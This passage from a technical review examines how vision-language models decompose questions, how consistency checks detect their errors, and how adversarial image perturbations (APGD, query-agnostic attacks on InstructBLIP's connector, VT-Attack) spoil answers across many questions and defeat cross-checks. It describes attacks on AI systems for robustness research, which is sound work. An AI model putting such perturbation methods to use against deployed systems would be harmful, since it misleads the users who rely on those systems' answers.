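An extended version, DecoVQA+, adds a preliminary step to each example. The model must say whether it would answer directly, and the correct reply is "yes" for simple questions and "no" for complex ones. Zhang and colleagues also added a penalty for getting this decision wrong:

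$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{decide}}=-\big[y\log P(\text{yes})+(1-y)\log(1-P(\text{yes}))\big]$$

Here *y* is 1 if the correct answer is "yes" and 0 if it is "no", and *P*(yes) is the probability the model gives to "yes" when "no" is the only alternative. The penalty is largest when the model is confident and wrong. Training minimises a weighted sum of this penalty and the usual next-token prediction loss.

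A separate test of the decision used another 200 simple and 200 complex questions, on which random guessing would score 50%. The last column below gives those results, and the other columns give answer accuracy, both before and after training.

| Model | A-OKVQA | GQA | VQA-Introspect | Decision to decompose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-v2 | 41.2% → 64.0% | 44.2% → 51.7% | 62.1% → 72.5% | 46.8% → 71.5% |
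| LLaVA-1.5 | 67.7% → 73.9% | 52.1% → 56.7% | 67.2% → 75.8% | 49.3% → 75.0% |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 71.4% → 73.3% | 53.5% → 59.1% | 77.8% → 83.9% | 48.0% → 61.8% |
| InternVL-Chat-V1.5 | 80.7% → 83.7% | 64.8% → 66.8% | 80.5% → 87.3% | 58.3% → 68.3% |

Before training, three of the four models were no better than chance at deciding whether to decompose a question. Even after training, every model made the wrong decision on at least a quarter of the questions. Each question also has a fixed label, although whether it needs decomposing depends on the model. For example, to find complex questions in A-OKVQA, Zhang and colleagues looked for ones that MiniGPT-v2 answered incorrectly when asked directly but correctly after decomposition.

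Good prompts were no substitute for training. When Zhang and colleagues gave LLaVA-1.5 the two example decompositions from Khan and colleagues' prompt, its sub-questions improved by about 20 to 30 points on each criterion. But its accuracy fell by 2.6 points on A-OKVQA and 0.8 points on GQA, and rose by only 0.2 points on VQA-Introspect. This comparison didn't use Khan and colleagues' confidence threshold, so it tests their prompt but not their selection rule.

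Zhang and colleagues' comparisons leave out a model trained on the same questions with direct answers only, so part of the gain could come from training on similar questions rather than from decomposition. *Self-Questioning Vision-Language Models* (Amjith, 2026) made that comparison with a newer model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs. One version earned a reward for a correct direct answer, while the other earned it only if it also wrote and answered at least one sub-question first.

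On 500 A-OKVQA questions, the untrained model scored 46.8%, the direct version 51.6% and the self-questioning version 52.2%. The direct and self-questioning versions differ by three questions, which could easily be chance. The self-questioning version corrected 69 of the untrained model's wrong answers but got 42 wrong that the untrained model had right, a net gain of 27. The direct version had a net gain of 24 without sub-questions.

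Sub-questions made answers considerably less accurate on easier material. On CLEVR, a set of simple questions about computer-generated shapes, the untrained model scored 97.4%. The self-questioning model scored 81.0% when it had to write sub-questions and 97.6% when it could answer directly, so it could still interpret the images, and the extra steps caused the drop. Scoring may explain some of the lost marks on such tests, because Amjith counted an answer as correct only if it contained the expected words, and the model sometimes found the right concept but then rephrased it.

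### How decomposition goes wrong

Zhang and colleagues warn that irrelevant sub-questions can mislead the model as well as waste effort. Other sub-questions only reword the original question. When asked "What sport is being played?", Amjith's model sometimes wrote "What activity are the people doing?" and "What game is this?"

Leading sub-questions are worse because they supply a conclusion before the VLM has checked the image. In one failure that Khan and colleagues report, the original question was what sits around a table, and the decomposer produced the statement "people sit around a table". If that statement were false, the VLM would have had to contradict its prompt to answer correctly.

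Sub-questions can also leave out something essential, and the omission is easy to miss when it concerns how facts fit together. *Atomic Visual Entailment* (Vethiappan, Soydaner and Wijnholds, 2026) gives the example of a claim that a person is walking their dog while skating. If a system checks separately that someone is walking a dog and that someone is skating, two different people could satisfy the checks. Vethiappan and colleagues also looked for plainer omissions in 100 decompositions from each of three language models. The best model covered the whole claim in 96 cases and the weakest in 88.

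A model may rely on a wrong sub-answer even though the image is still available. *Seeing Right, Writing Wrong* (2026) studies this with spatial questions, such as which of two objects is closer. Once an open VLM writes down a spatial relation, it bases its final answer on that sentence and largely ignores the image. In five of six models, replacing the first written relation with the true one raised accuracy to 14–35 points above direct answering. Frontier closed models mostly avoided the problem. As a possible remedy, *More Thought, Less Accuracy?* (2025) proposes giving the model the image again at regular intervals during its reasoning.

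An aggregator can make the opposite mistake, ignoring the sub-answers and answering from habit. This is hard to notice because these answers are often correct. The language model inside the larger BLIP-2 answered 63.8% of the VQA-Introspect questions correctly with no image and no sub-questions. Even when the sub-answers look relevant, the final answer may not follow from them. In an example that Amjith presents as a useful decomposition, the model reported that people were skiing down a mountain and that they were on the slope, then gave "Mountain peak" as its final answer. Changing a sub-answer and checking whether the final answer changes is a better test than reading such explanations.

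### Tests on current models

Vethiappan and colleagues ran the closest recent test of external decomposition. They used Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3-8B to judge whether an image supports a written claim, contradicts it or leaves it undecided. A text-only language model split each claim into simple facts, and the VLMs judged 17,901 test claims using several methods.

The first method judged each fact separately and combined the results with a fixed rule. The system accepted a claim only if the image supported every fact, and called it contradicted if the image contradicted any fact. Compared with judging the whole claim at once, this corrected 468 wrong answers but made 644 right answers wrong, a net loss of about one percentage point in accuracy. The facts work like required sub-questions, but nearly two-thirds of the claims contained only one. On claims with two or more, the method was less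 accurate than judging the whole claim.

Keeping the facts together worked slightly better. The VLM scored 75.7% when it received all the facts in one prompt and 76.5% when it split the claim and judged it in a single reply, compared with a best result of 75.4% for whole claims. These gains are smaller than the 2.9 points of accuracy InternVL3 lost when asked to follow a more structured prompt with no decomposition.

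The methods made different mistakes, though. Judging the whole claim and judging the facts together differed by only 0.3 points in accuracy, but they gave different verdicts on 2,367 claims. Vethiappan and colleagues tried to use this by collecting twelve verdicts per claim, from two VLMs, three methods and two prompt styles. A majority vote reached 76.9% accuracy. A small classifier reached 80.3% after being trained on about 38,000 labelled examples to predict the correct verdict from the pattern of answers and their confidence.

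Most of that improvement did not require decomposition. On held-out examples, a classifier given only four whole-claim verdicts reached 78.8%. One given four verdicts from decomposed claims reached 79.4%, and one given all twelve reached 80.1%. Decomposition therefore added about one point to a system that had labelled data and could make twelve VLM calls per claim.

Current models often reason in steps without an external decomposer, and that doesn't reliably help with images either. In *ActionLens* (2026), a test about actions and interactions, Qwen3.5-27B answered 76.4% of the interaction questions correctly when told to choose an option directly, but only 39.6% when told to make a plan and then solve the question. The smaller Qwen3.5-4B's overall accuracy also fell, from 60.4% to 56.4%, though its score on questions about where people were looking rose from 33.6% to 42.4%. Like Amjith's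 prompts, these produce one continuous reply, so the results don't show what would happen if a system asked each sub-question separately.

According to *Learning Adaptive Reasoning Paths for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026), Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking, a model trained to reason at length, could answer 32.1% of 1,000 sampled questions correctly without describing the image or reasoning first. Sub-questions can't improve accuracy on such questions, but they can add unnecessary computation or lead the model to a wrong answer.

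Some recent models can also crop and enlarge part of an image as they reason, a technique that OpenAI's o3 made popular. Unlike sub-questions about a fixed image, this gives the encoder a new input, so it may pick up details that it missed the first time. However, *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use* (2026) examines six such models on five tests of fine detail and finds that the technique often brings marginal gains or even losses compared with direct answering, while using far more text.

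Training a model to crop images can improve it even when the crops contribute little. *Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection* (2026) summarises recent studies as finding that most of the improvement comes from the model's increased ability, not from the enlarged images. *Thinking Once Is Enough* (2026) describes how one group separated the two effects by testing the same model with and without the cropping tool at several points during training. It adds that crops may still be necessary in some cases.

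For current open models, external decomposition seems to add about a percentage point at best when the system keeps the facts together, and it can lower accuracy when the system judges them separately. There is less evidence on the strongest closed models. *Seeing Right, Writing Wrong* tested three of them on written reasoning, but an external decomposer would also have to improve on any steps these models already take on their own.

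## Can disagreement between answers show that one is wrong?

If a VLM's answers identify the same birds in a photograph as ducks and then as geese, at least one answer is wrong. Yang and colleagues used this idea to build an error detector called Decompose and Compare Consistency (DeCC). DeCC labels the VLM's direct answer reliable or unreliable without changing it, whereas selective decomposition replaces doubtful answers with new ones.

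### How DeCC reaches a verdict

1. The VLM under test answers the original question directly.
2. A decomposer looks at the image and writes as many sub-questions as it considers necessary.
3. The VLM under test answers each sub-question from the image.
4. Two reasoners use the sub-answers to answer the original question again. One is the VLM itself, and the other is a language model that never receives the image.
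5. The system compares each reasoned answer with the direct answer. If both match it, the label is "reliable". If neither does, the label is "unreliable".
6. If only one matches, the decomposer reads the sub-answers so far and writes more sub-questions. The VLM answers them, and both reasoners try again.

The second round often resolves the disagreement because one reasoner changes its answer. If the reasoners still disagree on the label and neither comparison has changed since the first round, the system follows the text-only reasoner, which has no visual biases. If both comparisons have changed, it follows the VLM, on the assumption that a VLM rarely changes its first answer without good reason. Both tie-break rules are guesses about how the models behave, and the experiments don't test them separately.

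In one of Yang and colleagues' examples, the VLM had to choose the type of bird from four options and picked ducks. It then answered "geese" to the sub-question "What type of birds are visible in the water?" When it reasoned over its own sub-answers, it went back to ducks, while the text-only reasoner chose Canadian geese. A second round established only that the birds were white and floating, and neither reasoner changed its answer. The system followed the text-only reasoner and correctly labelled "ducks" unreliable. The sub-question that exposed the mistake mostly reworded the original question, so a paraphrase might have exposed it too.

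DeCC also has simpler variants that use only one of the reasoners, with either one round or two.

### Scoring an error detector

Yang and colleagues score the labels in two ways. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the label and the truth:

$$\text{Brier}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(R_i-a_i)^2$$

Here *R* is 1 if the system labels an answer reliable and 0 if it doesn't, and *a* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if wrong. Because both are either 0 or 1, the Brier score is the share of labels that are mistaken, so lower is better.

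Effective Reliability counts an "unreliable" label as an abstention. The system gets 1 for each right answer it accepts, -1 for each wrong answer it accepts, and 0 for each answer it rejects. The final score is the average.

Suppose 70 of 100 answers are right. Accepting them all gives an Effective Reliability of (70 − 30)/100 = 0.40 and a Brier score of 0.30. Then suppose a check rejects 20 of the 30 wrong answers and 10 of the 70 right ones. The system now accepts 60 right answers and 10 wrong ones, so Effective Reliability rises to (60 − 10)/100 = 0.50. The check makes 20 mistakes, accepting 10 wrong answers and rejecting 10 right ones, so the Brier score falls to 0.20.

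The two measures carry the same information once accuracy is known, because Effective Reliability equals accuracy minus the Brier score. Neither shows how often the system abstains. These three checks on the same 100 answers get identical scores:

| Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | Coverage | Errors among accepted answers | Brier score | Effective Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
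| 10 of 30 | 0 of 70 | 90% | 22% | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 20 of 30 | 10 of 70 | 70% | 14% | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 30 of 30 | 20 of 70 | 50% | 0% | 0.20 | 0.50 |

Someone sorting holiday photographs might prefer the check in the top row to the one in the bottom row, which might suit someone reading X-rays better. Subtracting 5 points instead of 1 for each accepted wrong answer would separate the checks' scores. The top row would score 0.70 − 0.20 × 5 = −0.30, the middle row 0.10 and the bottom row 0.50.

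A check's value also depends on how often the VLM is wrong. The check in the middle row rejects two-thirds of wrong answers and one-seventh of right ones. If the model were right 90% of the time, a check with those rates would reject about 7 wrong answers and 13 right ones out of every 100 answers, and Effective Reliability would fall from 0.80 to 0.74. The condition for improvement is the same inequality that applies to second tries in selective decomposition. At these rates, the check helps only if more than about 18% of the direct answers are wrong, so a more accurate model needs a more precise check.

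### Results on six tasks

Yang and colleagues tested DeCC on 800 to 1,000 questions from each of six datasets. A-OKVQA and VCR contain questions about photographs that require everyday knowledge. In SNLI-VE, the VLM judges whether an image supports a statement. In the version of Winoground used here, it chooses which of two captions fits an image, where both captions have the same words in a different order. MMMU covers college subjects, and MathVista covers mathematics with figures.

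They compared DeCC with three kinds of existing check. Answer likelihood uses the probability that the VLM gives to the words of its answer. Stated confidence uses the VLM's own rating of how sure it is, given as a percentage or in words. Paraphrase agreement counts how many of the VLM's replies to four rewordings of the question differ from its direct answer. The table gives mean Brier scores in percent.

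| Method | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Idefics2-8B | InternVL1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer likelihood | 37.4 | 35.6 | 27.6 |
| Stated confidence, percentage | 50.1 | 42.8 | 37.4 |
| Stated confidence, words | 50.8 | 38.3 | 43.9 |
| Paraphrase agreement | 34.3 | 36.4 | 32.0 |
| DeCC, VLM reasoner, one round | 36.7 | 30.8 | **26.8** |
| DeCC, text-only reasoner, two rounds | **31.3** | 32.5 | 30.9 |
| DeCC, both reasoners | 31.4 | **30.5** | 29.1 |

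Compared with the best existing method for each model, DeCC's best variant lowered the score by 3.0 points for LLaVA, 5.1 for Idefics2 and 0.8 for InternVL, the strongest of the three models. For every model, one of the two forms of stated confidence did worst.

The best DeCC variant was different for each model, but a user has to choose one in advance. No single variant beats the best existing method on all three models. The variant with both reasoners comes closest, but it does 1.5 points worse than answer likelihood on InternVL. Yang and colleagues also gave the likelihood and paraphrase checks the thresholds that scored best for each model, so those methods had a similar advantage. A user who picked one method for all three models would average 30.3 with DeCC using both reasoners, compared with 33.5 with answer likelihood. Yang and colleagues consider it an advantage that DeCC needs no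 labelled examples to set a threshold, but choosing the right variant would require some.

The results suggest that weak VLMs need an outside reasoner, while strong ones can make good use of their own sub-answers, but three models are too few to establish this. InternVL wrote the sub-questions for all three, so LLaVA and Idefics2 had help from a stronger model that could see the image. Only InternVL was checked without that help, and it gained least. Anyone able to run InternVL as the decomposer could instead ask it the original question. It answered 68% correctly on average, compared with 60% for Idefics2 and about half for LLaVA.

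InternVL's gain is small on average, but it also varies widely between tasks. In the next table, the scores for accepting every answer follow from InternVL's accuracy, and the DeCC column uses the variant that did best for this model.

| Task | Accept every answer | Answer likelihood | Paraphrase agreement | DeCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI-VE | 29.8 | **28.0** | 30.1 | 33.2 |
| VCR | 29.5 | **27.5** | 28.1 | 28.3 |
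| A-OKVQA | 11.5 | 12.1 | **11.0** | 11.9 |
| Winoground | 21.4 | 24.0 | 21.1 | **18.9** |
| MMMU | 56.3 | **37.3** | 48.8 | 44.9 |
| MathVista | 44.0 | 36.5 | 52.9 | **23.8** |

DeCC's whole lead comes from MathVista. On the other five tasks, DeCC averages 27.4 and answer likelihood averages 25.8. On SNLI-VE and A-OKVQA, this variant of DeCC did worse than using no check.

DeCC also lost on two tasks with LLaVA (lower scores are better). On Winoground, stated confidence scored 27.6 and DeCC's best variant 34.6. The scores imply that LLaVA called itself confident every time, which detects no errors, and that stated confidence won only because asking for it happened to make LLaVA's answers more accurate. On MathVista, answer likelihood scored 25.9 and DeCC 30.7. LLaVA got only 24.5% of those questions right, so rejecting every answer would have scored 24.5 and beaten both.

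DeCC takes much longer than reading a probability. With Idefics2 on A-OKVQA, it averaged 5.2 seconds per question, compared with 3.9 seconds for paraphrase agreement and 0.16 seconds for the direct answer with its likelihood. The second round ran on about a quarter of the questions. Writing the sub-questions with InternVL took up most of DeCC's time, but a user could save them and reuse them to check several models.

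### Choosing how often to answer

DeCC's two labels fix the balance between errors and abstentions. Selective answering, usually called selective prediction, makes that balance adjustable. A selector gives each answer a confidence score, and the system abstains when the score is below a chosen threshold. Lowering the threshold raises both coverage, the share of questions answered, and risk, the share of accepted answers that are wrong. *Variational Visual Question Answering for Uncertainty-Aware Selective Prediction* (2025) describes this trade-off as unavoidable, though better confidence estimates reduce the risk at any given coverage. Its method improves the VLM's confidence estimates directly, without asking more questions.

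Paraphrase agreement can supply such a score by counting how many rewordings of a question leave the answer unchanged. In *Consistency and Uncertainty*, Khan and Fu (2024) generated the rewordings with a small model that wrote questions to fit the image and the VLM's answer. Many of these weren't true paraphrases. For a surfing photograph and the answer "water", the model wrote "where is the surfboard?" and "what is the man surfing on?"

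On OK-VQA, answers that stayed the same across more rewordings of the question were more often right. With up to 20% errors allowed, the model BLIP could answer 25% of all questions when they were ranked by its own confidence. Among only the questions where the answers to all five rewordings agreed, it could answer 44%, but these questions made up about 40% of the dataset, so that is roughly 18% of all questions. Requiring full agreement as well as high confidence therefore reduced the number of questions BLIP could answer at that error rate. Agreement is more useful when a model's provider hides its confidence scores, but it is weak evidence alone, since between 40% and 45% of the answers with full agreement were wrong.

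Khan and Fu also tested what they call adversarial questions, from the AdVQA dataset. People wrote these questions to trip up a VQA model, but the images are unaltered, so the results concern ordinary errors on hard questions. Agreement helped little. If up to 30% of its answers were allowed to be wrong, BLIP could answer 9% of all the questions but only 4% of those with full agreement. A second model, ALBEF, could answer 7% of all the questions and 12% of those with full agreement.

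In *SIEVES*, Rodriguez and Rohrbach (2026) object that consistency checks require far more computation than answering and give only coarse scores. In their alternative, the answering model crops the parts of the image it relied on. A small selector, trained on labelled examples, then estimates whether the answer is correct, whether the crops contain the relevant region and whether they support the answer. The confidence score is the weighted sum of these estimates.

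They trained the selector on one open model's answers and applied it to OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini-3-Pro. The next table compares its coverage with that of a selector that received the same crops but was trained only to predict correctness.

| Dataset and tolerated error rate | Answering model | Correctness only | SIEVES |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdVQA, 10% | o3 | 3.8% | 8.2% |
| AdVQA, 10% | Gemini-3-Pro | 32.5% | 33.3% |
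| MME-RealWorld-Lite, 5% | o3 | 0.1% | 1.7% |
| MME-RealWorld-Lite, 5% | Gemini-3-Pro | 1.2% | 12.2% |

Gemini-3-Pro answered 81% of the AdVQA questions correctly, but a user who accepted a 10% error rate could have used its answers to only a third of the questions. Its wrong answers were hard to identify even with a trained selector. Rodriguez and Rohrbach's main comparison doesn't include DeCC or paraphrase agreement, so it doesn't show whether SIEVES finds errors that those checks miss.

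### False agreement

Cross-checking misses an error when a shared bias makes every answer wrong in the same way (false agreement). For example, a VLM that mistakes wheat noodles for rice noodles may also report a translucent texture, so its sub-answers support the wrong verdict.

Yang and colleagues' results show how common this can be. When LLaVA acted as its own reasoner on MathVista, Effective Reliability was −21.8%, meaning that DeCC accepted 218 more wrong answers than right ones for every 1,000 questions. With the text-only reasoner, the excess fell to 62. Yang and colleagues try to limit shared bias by varying the sub-questions. In each dataset, the average question has sub-questions of at least two types, such as "how many" or "what colour". This variety makes the VLM's habit of answering yes less dangerous, but it doesn't help when the VLM has misperceived an object.

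Generated charts allow a cleaner measurement, because the right answer is known from the data used to draw them. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Consistency Has a Computable Blind Spot*, asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B 900 questions about such charts and repeated each question on eight redrawn versions of the chart. On 97 questions, the model's answer was wrong even though its readings were consistent across at least three-quarters of the redrawn versions. In a smaller test, a check that varied both the question's wording and the chart's style caught none of ten such errors.

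The problem is that agreement measures how concentrated a model's answers are, whether or not they are right. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?*, work out when concentration is enough. Let *P*(*a*\*) be the probability that the model gives the right answer across the variations, and let β be the probability of its most common wrong answer. Suppose the wrong answers are spread out, so that

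$$\beta\le\frac{1-P(a^*)}{L}$$

A wrong answer can then have a share of at most 1/*L*, so any answer with a larger share must be right. If errors divide evenly between two wrong answers, *L* is 2 and any answer with a share above 50% is right. If all errors fall on one wrong answer, *L* is 1 and even full agreement can't show that an answer is right. *L* is always 1 for yes-or-no questions, because they have only one wrong answer. On the questions where the three tested VLMs' most common answer was wrong, the median *L* was between 1.33 and 1.50, which gives thresholds of 67% to 75%. These thresholds apply to the model's underlying probabilities, and the most common answer's share among eight replies tends to overstate its probability.

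Training can make a model's answers agree more often while making them less accurate. Khanbayov and Kurban trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B to give the majority answer among eight of its own replies. On chart types left out of training, agreement rose in all five runs, while the accuracy of the majority answer fell by 10 to 27 percentage points. They note that another group reported gains from similar training on natural images, with different models and a different way of combining answers.

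Asking for answers that should differ can expose false agreement. Suppose a bar stands at 20 and the model reads 30 because it always adds 10. If the data is doubled and the chart redrawn, the model's reading should double to 60, but it will be 50. A model that reads every value 50% too high would pass this test, going from 30 to 60. It would fail if 5 were added to the data instead, because its reading would rise to 37.5 rather than the expected 35. In *Consistency Has a Computable Blind Spot*, edits of this kind caught 54% of the 97 false agreements, while answer likelihood caught 26% at the same rate of false alarms. The method requires the data behind the image, so it can't be used on photographs.

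For photographs, a system can ask a question and its opposite. A VLM that answers "yes" to both "Is the bowl full?" and "Is the bowl empty?" shows a tendency to say yes that rewording either question might never reveal. *VisualOverload* (2025) pairs each yes-or-no question about crowded scenes with its logical opposite. On average, models answered 83.3% of the pairs consistently in the easier task but 60.6% in the harder reasoning task. Some models fell below the rate expected from random guessing, which suggests that they relied on a shortcut, such as favouring one reply.

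### False alarms

A false alarm occurs when a faulty sub-question or sub-answer contradicts a correct answer, as when the VLM recognises rice noodle soup but misjudges its texture. The sub-answers may also be correct but leave out the deciding fact, so a reasoner without the image has to guess. DeCC compares answers by matching text, so on open-ended questions it could also count two phrasings of the same answer as a conflict.

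On A-OKVQA, DeCC judged InternVL's answers much less accurately when the reasoner could not see the image. InternVL got 88.5% of the questions right, so accepting every answer gives a Brier score of 11.5. With the text-only reasoner and one round, DeCC scored 22.2, so it must have rejected at least 107 right answers per 1,000 questions, and most of the answers it rejected were right. A second round lowered the score only to 18.8. With InternVL as its own reasoner, the score was 11.9, close to the score for accepting every answer.

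Disagreement is more informative when the short question is about the exact fact in doubt. *Self-Consistency as a Free Lunch* (2025) gives the example of a model that mentions a potted plant in its caption, then answers "no" when asked whether the image contains one. The answer directly contradicts the caption. In a manual check of 100 short questions for each of two LLaVA models, such mismatches were a precise sign of invented content. This method suits captions because they make many separate claims, but a question such as why one person is standing over another has no equally direct test.

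### Altered images

Yang and colleagues tested DeCC on ordinary benchmark images, so its false agreement and false alarm rates under attack are unknown. An attack that changes only the direct answer could make DeCC more effective, since the intact sub-answers would contradict that answer. A common-cause error could instead produce more false agreement. If the decomposer is a different VLM, as it was for LLaVA and Idefics2, the attack would affect the sub-questions only if the perturbation transferred to that VLM.

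Suppose an attack makes 60 of 100 answers wrong. If a check still rejected two-thirds of the wrong answers and one-seventh of the right ones, about 37% of the accepted answers would be wrong. If the attack also made the sub-answers agree with the wrong direct answers, so that the check rejected only a tenth of the wrong answers, that share would rise to about 61%.

Confidence scores might not reveal a wrong answer either. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) finds that abstaining on low-confidence answers works on ordinary inputs, but that confidence falls too little when the visual evidence is degraded. That study concerns missing or poor evidence in video, whereas an attacker can search for a perturbation that raises the model's confidence in a wrong answer.

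## Does an attack on one question also spoil the answers to others?

Extra questions protect a system only if some of their answers stay correct under attack. The number that do varies across experiments and depends largely on whether the attacker targeted one answer, the main object or the image's whole encoding.

### Attacks on the main object

Cui and colleagues report the best evidence that an attack on one question can leave the answers to others intact. They altered photographs so that CLIP would stop matching each one to the name of its main object, such as "a photo of a sheep". They then asked LLaVA questions from the VQA v2 dataset about the altered photographs. Two other sets of questions had no object labels, so for those they altered each image to stop CLIP matching it to a caption that LLaVA had written for the clean version. The table shows LLaVA's accuracy under APGD, a variant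 of PGD that adjusts its own step size.

| Task | Clean | ε = 8/255 | ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the main object (COCO) | 87.5% | 52.1% | 8.1% |
| Everyday questions (VQA v2) | 78.4% | 67.4% | 44.6% |
| "Is there a…" questions (POPE) | 85.6% | 73.8% | 65.0% |
| School science questions (ScienceQA) | 71.6% | 69.8% | 68.2% |

At the smaller budget, LLaVA's accuracy fell by 35 percentage points when it had to name the attacked object but by only 11 on VQA v2. The drop was largest on questions beginning with "what", such as "what animal" or "what color", and smallest on those beginning with "is", "has" or "can". Cui and colleagues conclude that a VLM resists an attack when the question is about something else in the picture.

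Guessing could produce much of the same pattern. A model that gets no usable information from the image will still answer about half of yes-or-no questions correctly, but it will rarely guess which animal is shown. Accuracy would therefore fall further on "what" questions even if the attack had destroyed all the visual information equally. The ScienceQA result is even weaker evidence. At the larger budget, CLIP could match almost none of the altered images to their captions, yet LLaVA lost only three points, and Cui and colleagues note that the text of these questions is often enough to answer them.

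The individual examples are more informative, though there are few of them and they come from the stronger attack. After one attack on a photograph of a white cockatoo, LLaVA called the animal a human but still gave its colour as white. It also said that palm trees showed the location was tropical, although the question had already described it that way. A cross-check might well have caught the mismatch between the animal's supposed identity and its colour.

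The result was worse for a photograph of a doughnut with white icing. LLaVA described the altered photograph as a bowl of shrimp and other seafood, identified the food as shrimp, and said that it was a healthy meal. These three wrong answers support each other. LLaVA correctly identified the colour of the surface under the food, but that answer doesn't help distinguish a doughnut from shrimp.

The POPE results matter most for decomposition because it often uses questions about whether an object is present. The answer to half of POPE's questions is "yes", so guessing scores 50%. LLaVA stayed well above that at both budgets. InstructBLIP fell from 82.8% to 66.9% at the smaller budget and to 52.0% at the larger one, which is barely better than guessing.

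### Query decomposition

These results led Cui and colleagues to try query decomposition, which asks LLaVA about each candidate class separately and picks the one with the highest confidence. Under APGD attacks, this was more accurate than asking for the main object.

| Dataset and method | Clean | ε = 8/255 | ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, plain | 87.5% | 52.1% | 8.1% |
| COCO, decomposed | 98.4% | 67.0% | 23.9% |
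| ImageNet, plain | 28.1% | 11.5% | 4.7% |
| ImageNet, decomposed | 90.6% | 57.3% | 27.2% |

The gains are large, but they don't show that an attack on one question leaves the answers to others intact. One of the 20 questions is about the correct class, which is what the attacker tried to hide. The method succeeds only if the model still favours that class over the other 19, so any improvement must come from making this judgement easier.

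The shortlist alone makes the decomposed method's task much easier. Suppose an attack makes a photograph of a cat look most like a toaster to the model. The plain method can then answer "toaster", but the decomposed method can do so only if "toaster" is among the 19 wrong classes chosen at random for the shortlist. If the full list has COCO's usual 80 classes, the chance of that is 19 in 79, or 24%. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes, it is about 2%. An attacker who knew the shortlist could instead push the image towards a class on it.

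The shortlist also helps on clean ImageNet photographs, because ImageNet has many closely related classes, including over a hundred breeds of dog. An answer of "dog" doesn't identify the breed, whereas a question about each candidate names it.

Cui and colleagues didn't test decomposition without the class descriptions, but they did run a separate test in which they kept the plain question and added a description of the correct object to the prompt. These are the results on COCO under APGD:

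| Model, given the correct description | Clean | ε = 8/255 | ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 93.7% | 72.6% | 37.7% |
| BLIP-2 | 97.7% | 87.3% | 98.4% |
| InstructBLIP | 88.9% | 68.7% | 89.2% |

BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP were slightly more accurate on the heavily altered images than on clean ones. Cui and colleagues suspect the altered images were so uninformative that the models ignored them and repeated the object from the description. An accuracy of 98.4% on this test is almost no evidence that the model can still recognise what an image shows.

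The gain from query decomposition probably doesn't come from the model repeating its prompt. Every candidate in that experiment has its own description, so a model that accepted whatever it read would have no reason to prefer the right one. LLaVA, the only model tested there, also showed no such recovery in the separate test. Still, that test gives reason to be wary of sub-questions that contain helpful facts. If a decomposer writes "Are the translucent rice noodles visible?", an attacked model may answer "yes" based on the question rather than the image.

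### Attacks on the shared encoding

An attacker who wants to spoil many answers doesn't have to aim at the main object. In *QAVA*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2025) studied a query-agnostic attack, which is meant to spoil answers to questions the attacker has not seen. The attack is designed to make the output of the Q-former, the connector in InstructBLIP, as different as possible from its output for the clean image. They drew the questions used during the attack at random from VQA v2, and most had nothing to do with the picture.

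The experiment tested InstructBLIP on 32 photographs with 50 questions each, using PGD with a budget of 8/255. For comparison, it also included attacks on the model's final answers. The scores below are percentages, with partial credit for answers that only some human annotators gave.

| What the attacker aimed at | Questions used in the attack | All | Open-ended | Number | Yes or no |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
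| No attack | none | 78.0 | 67.0 | 69.7 | 94.3 |
| Final answers | 1 unrelated | 62.8 | 45.2 | 60.1 | 85.7 |
| Final answers | 25 unrelated | 54.5 | 33.7 | 54.3 | 80.8 |
| Final answers | all 50 test questions | 42.4 | 17.6 | 50.6 | 71.1 |
| Connector output | 1 unrelated | 45.7 | 21.7 | 46.3 | 75.6 |
| Connector output | 25 unrelated | 44.1 | 20.2 | 46.6 | 73.3 |

An attack on the connector using 25 unrelated questions did nearly as much damage as an attack on the final answers by someone who knew all 50 test questions. Even one unrelated question was almost enough to do the same damage. Keeping the sub-questions secret would therefore have done little to protect the system.

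Attacks on a single final answer also lowered scores on other questions considerably. When Zhang, Xie and colleagues attacked the answer to one of the 50 test questions, the average score across all 50 fell from 78.0 to 57.1. Losing that one answer could lower the average by at most two points, so nearly all of the fall came from questions that the attack had not used.

The connector result is less obvious than it may seem, because InstructBLIP's Q-former receives the question as well as the encoded image. Its output for "What color is the bus?" differs from its output for "Is anyone smiling?", so an attack on one could have left the other intact. Zhang, Xie and colleagues say they have no full explanation for why unrelated questions work. The most likely explanation is that everything the Q-former extracts depends on the same image encoding, which the attack must damage to change the Q-former's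 output.

Yes-or-no answers withstood the attack better than open-ended ones, but some of them are correct by chance. If guessing scores 50%, InstructBLIP was 44 points above chance before the attack and 23 points above it afterwards. Some of those 23 points may not come from the image, because a model can often beat chance using only the wording of a question. When InstructBLIP used FlanT5-XL instead of Vicuna as its language model, the same attack lowered its yes-or-no score from 91.3 to 57.9.

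If a rule required three correct yes-or-no answers and errors were independent, the drop from 94.3 to 73.3 would cut its success rate from 84% to 39%. But Zhang, Xie and colleagues publish only averages, which don't show how often the wrong answers were about the same photographs.

A much larger test than the one with 32 photographs gave a similar result. It used 8,000 photographs from VizWiz, a dataset of pictures taken by blind people, with one question about each. Without an attack, the score was 33.1. Attacking the final answer to the actual question lowered it to 10.5, and attacking the connector with ten random questions from VQA v2 lowered it to 10.7.

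The attack also spoiled captions, although it had used only questions. InstructBLIP's CIDEr score, which measures how closely captions match those that people wrote, fell from 160.5 to 16.9. The system therefore could not have checked its answers against an unaffected description.

### Three targets, one model

These studies are hard to compare because they used different models and questions. Wang, Cao and colleagues (2024) made a more direct comparison in *Break the Visual Perception* by running several attacks on one VLM, Otter, with a budget of 8/255. One attack targeted the model's final output. Another, based on Cui and colleagues' method, targeted the match between the image and a caption. The paper's own attack, VT-Attack, doesn't use a question and aimed to disrupt the encoder's whole output, including the relationships between different parts of the image.

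People then judged Otter's replies to ten general questions, such as "Is there a pen in the image?", and ten detailed prompts, such as a request for a full description. The table gives the share of replies that were wrong.

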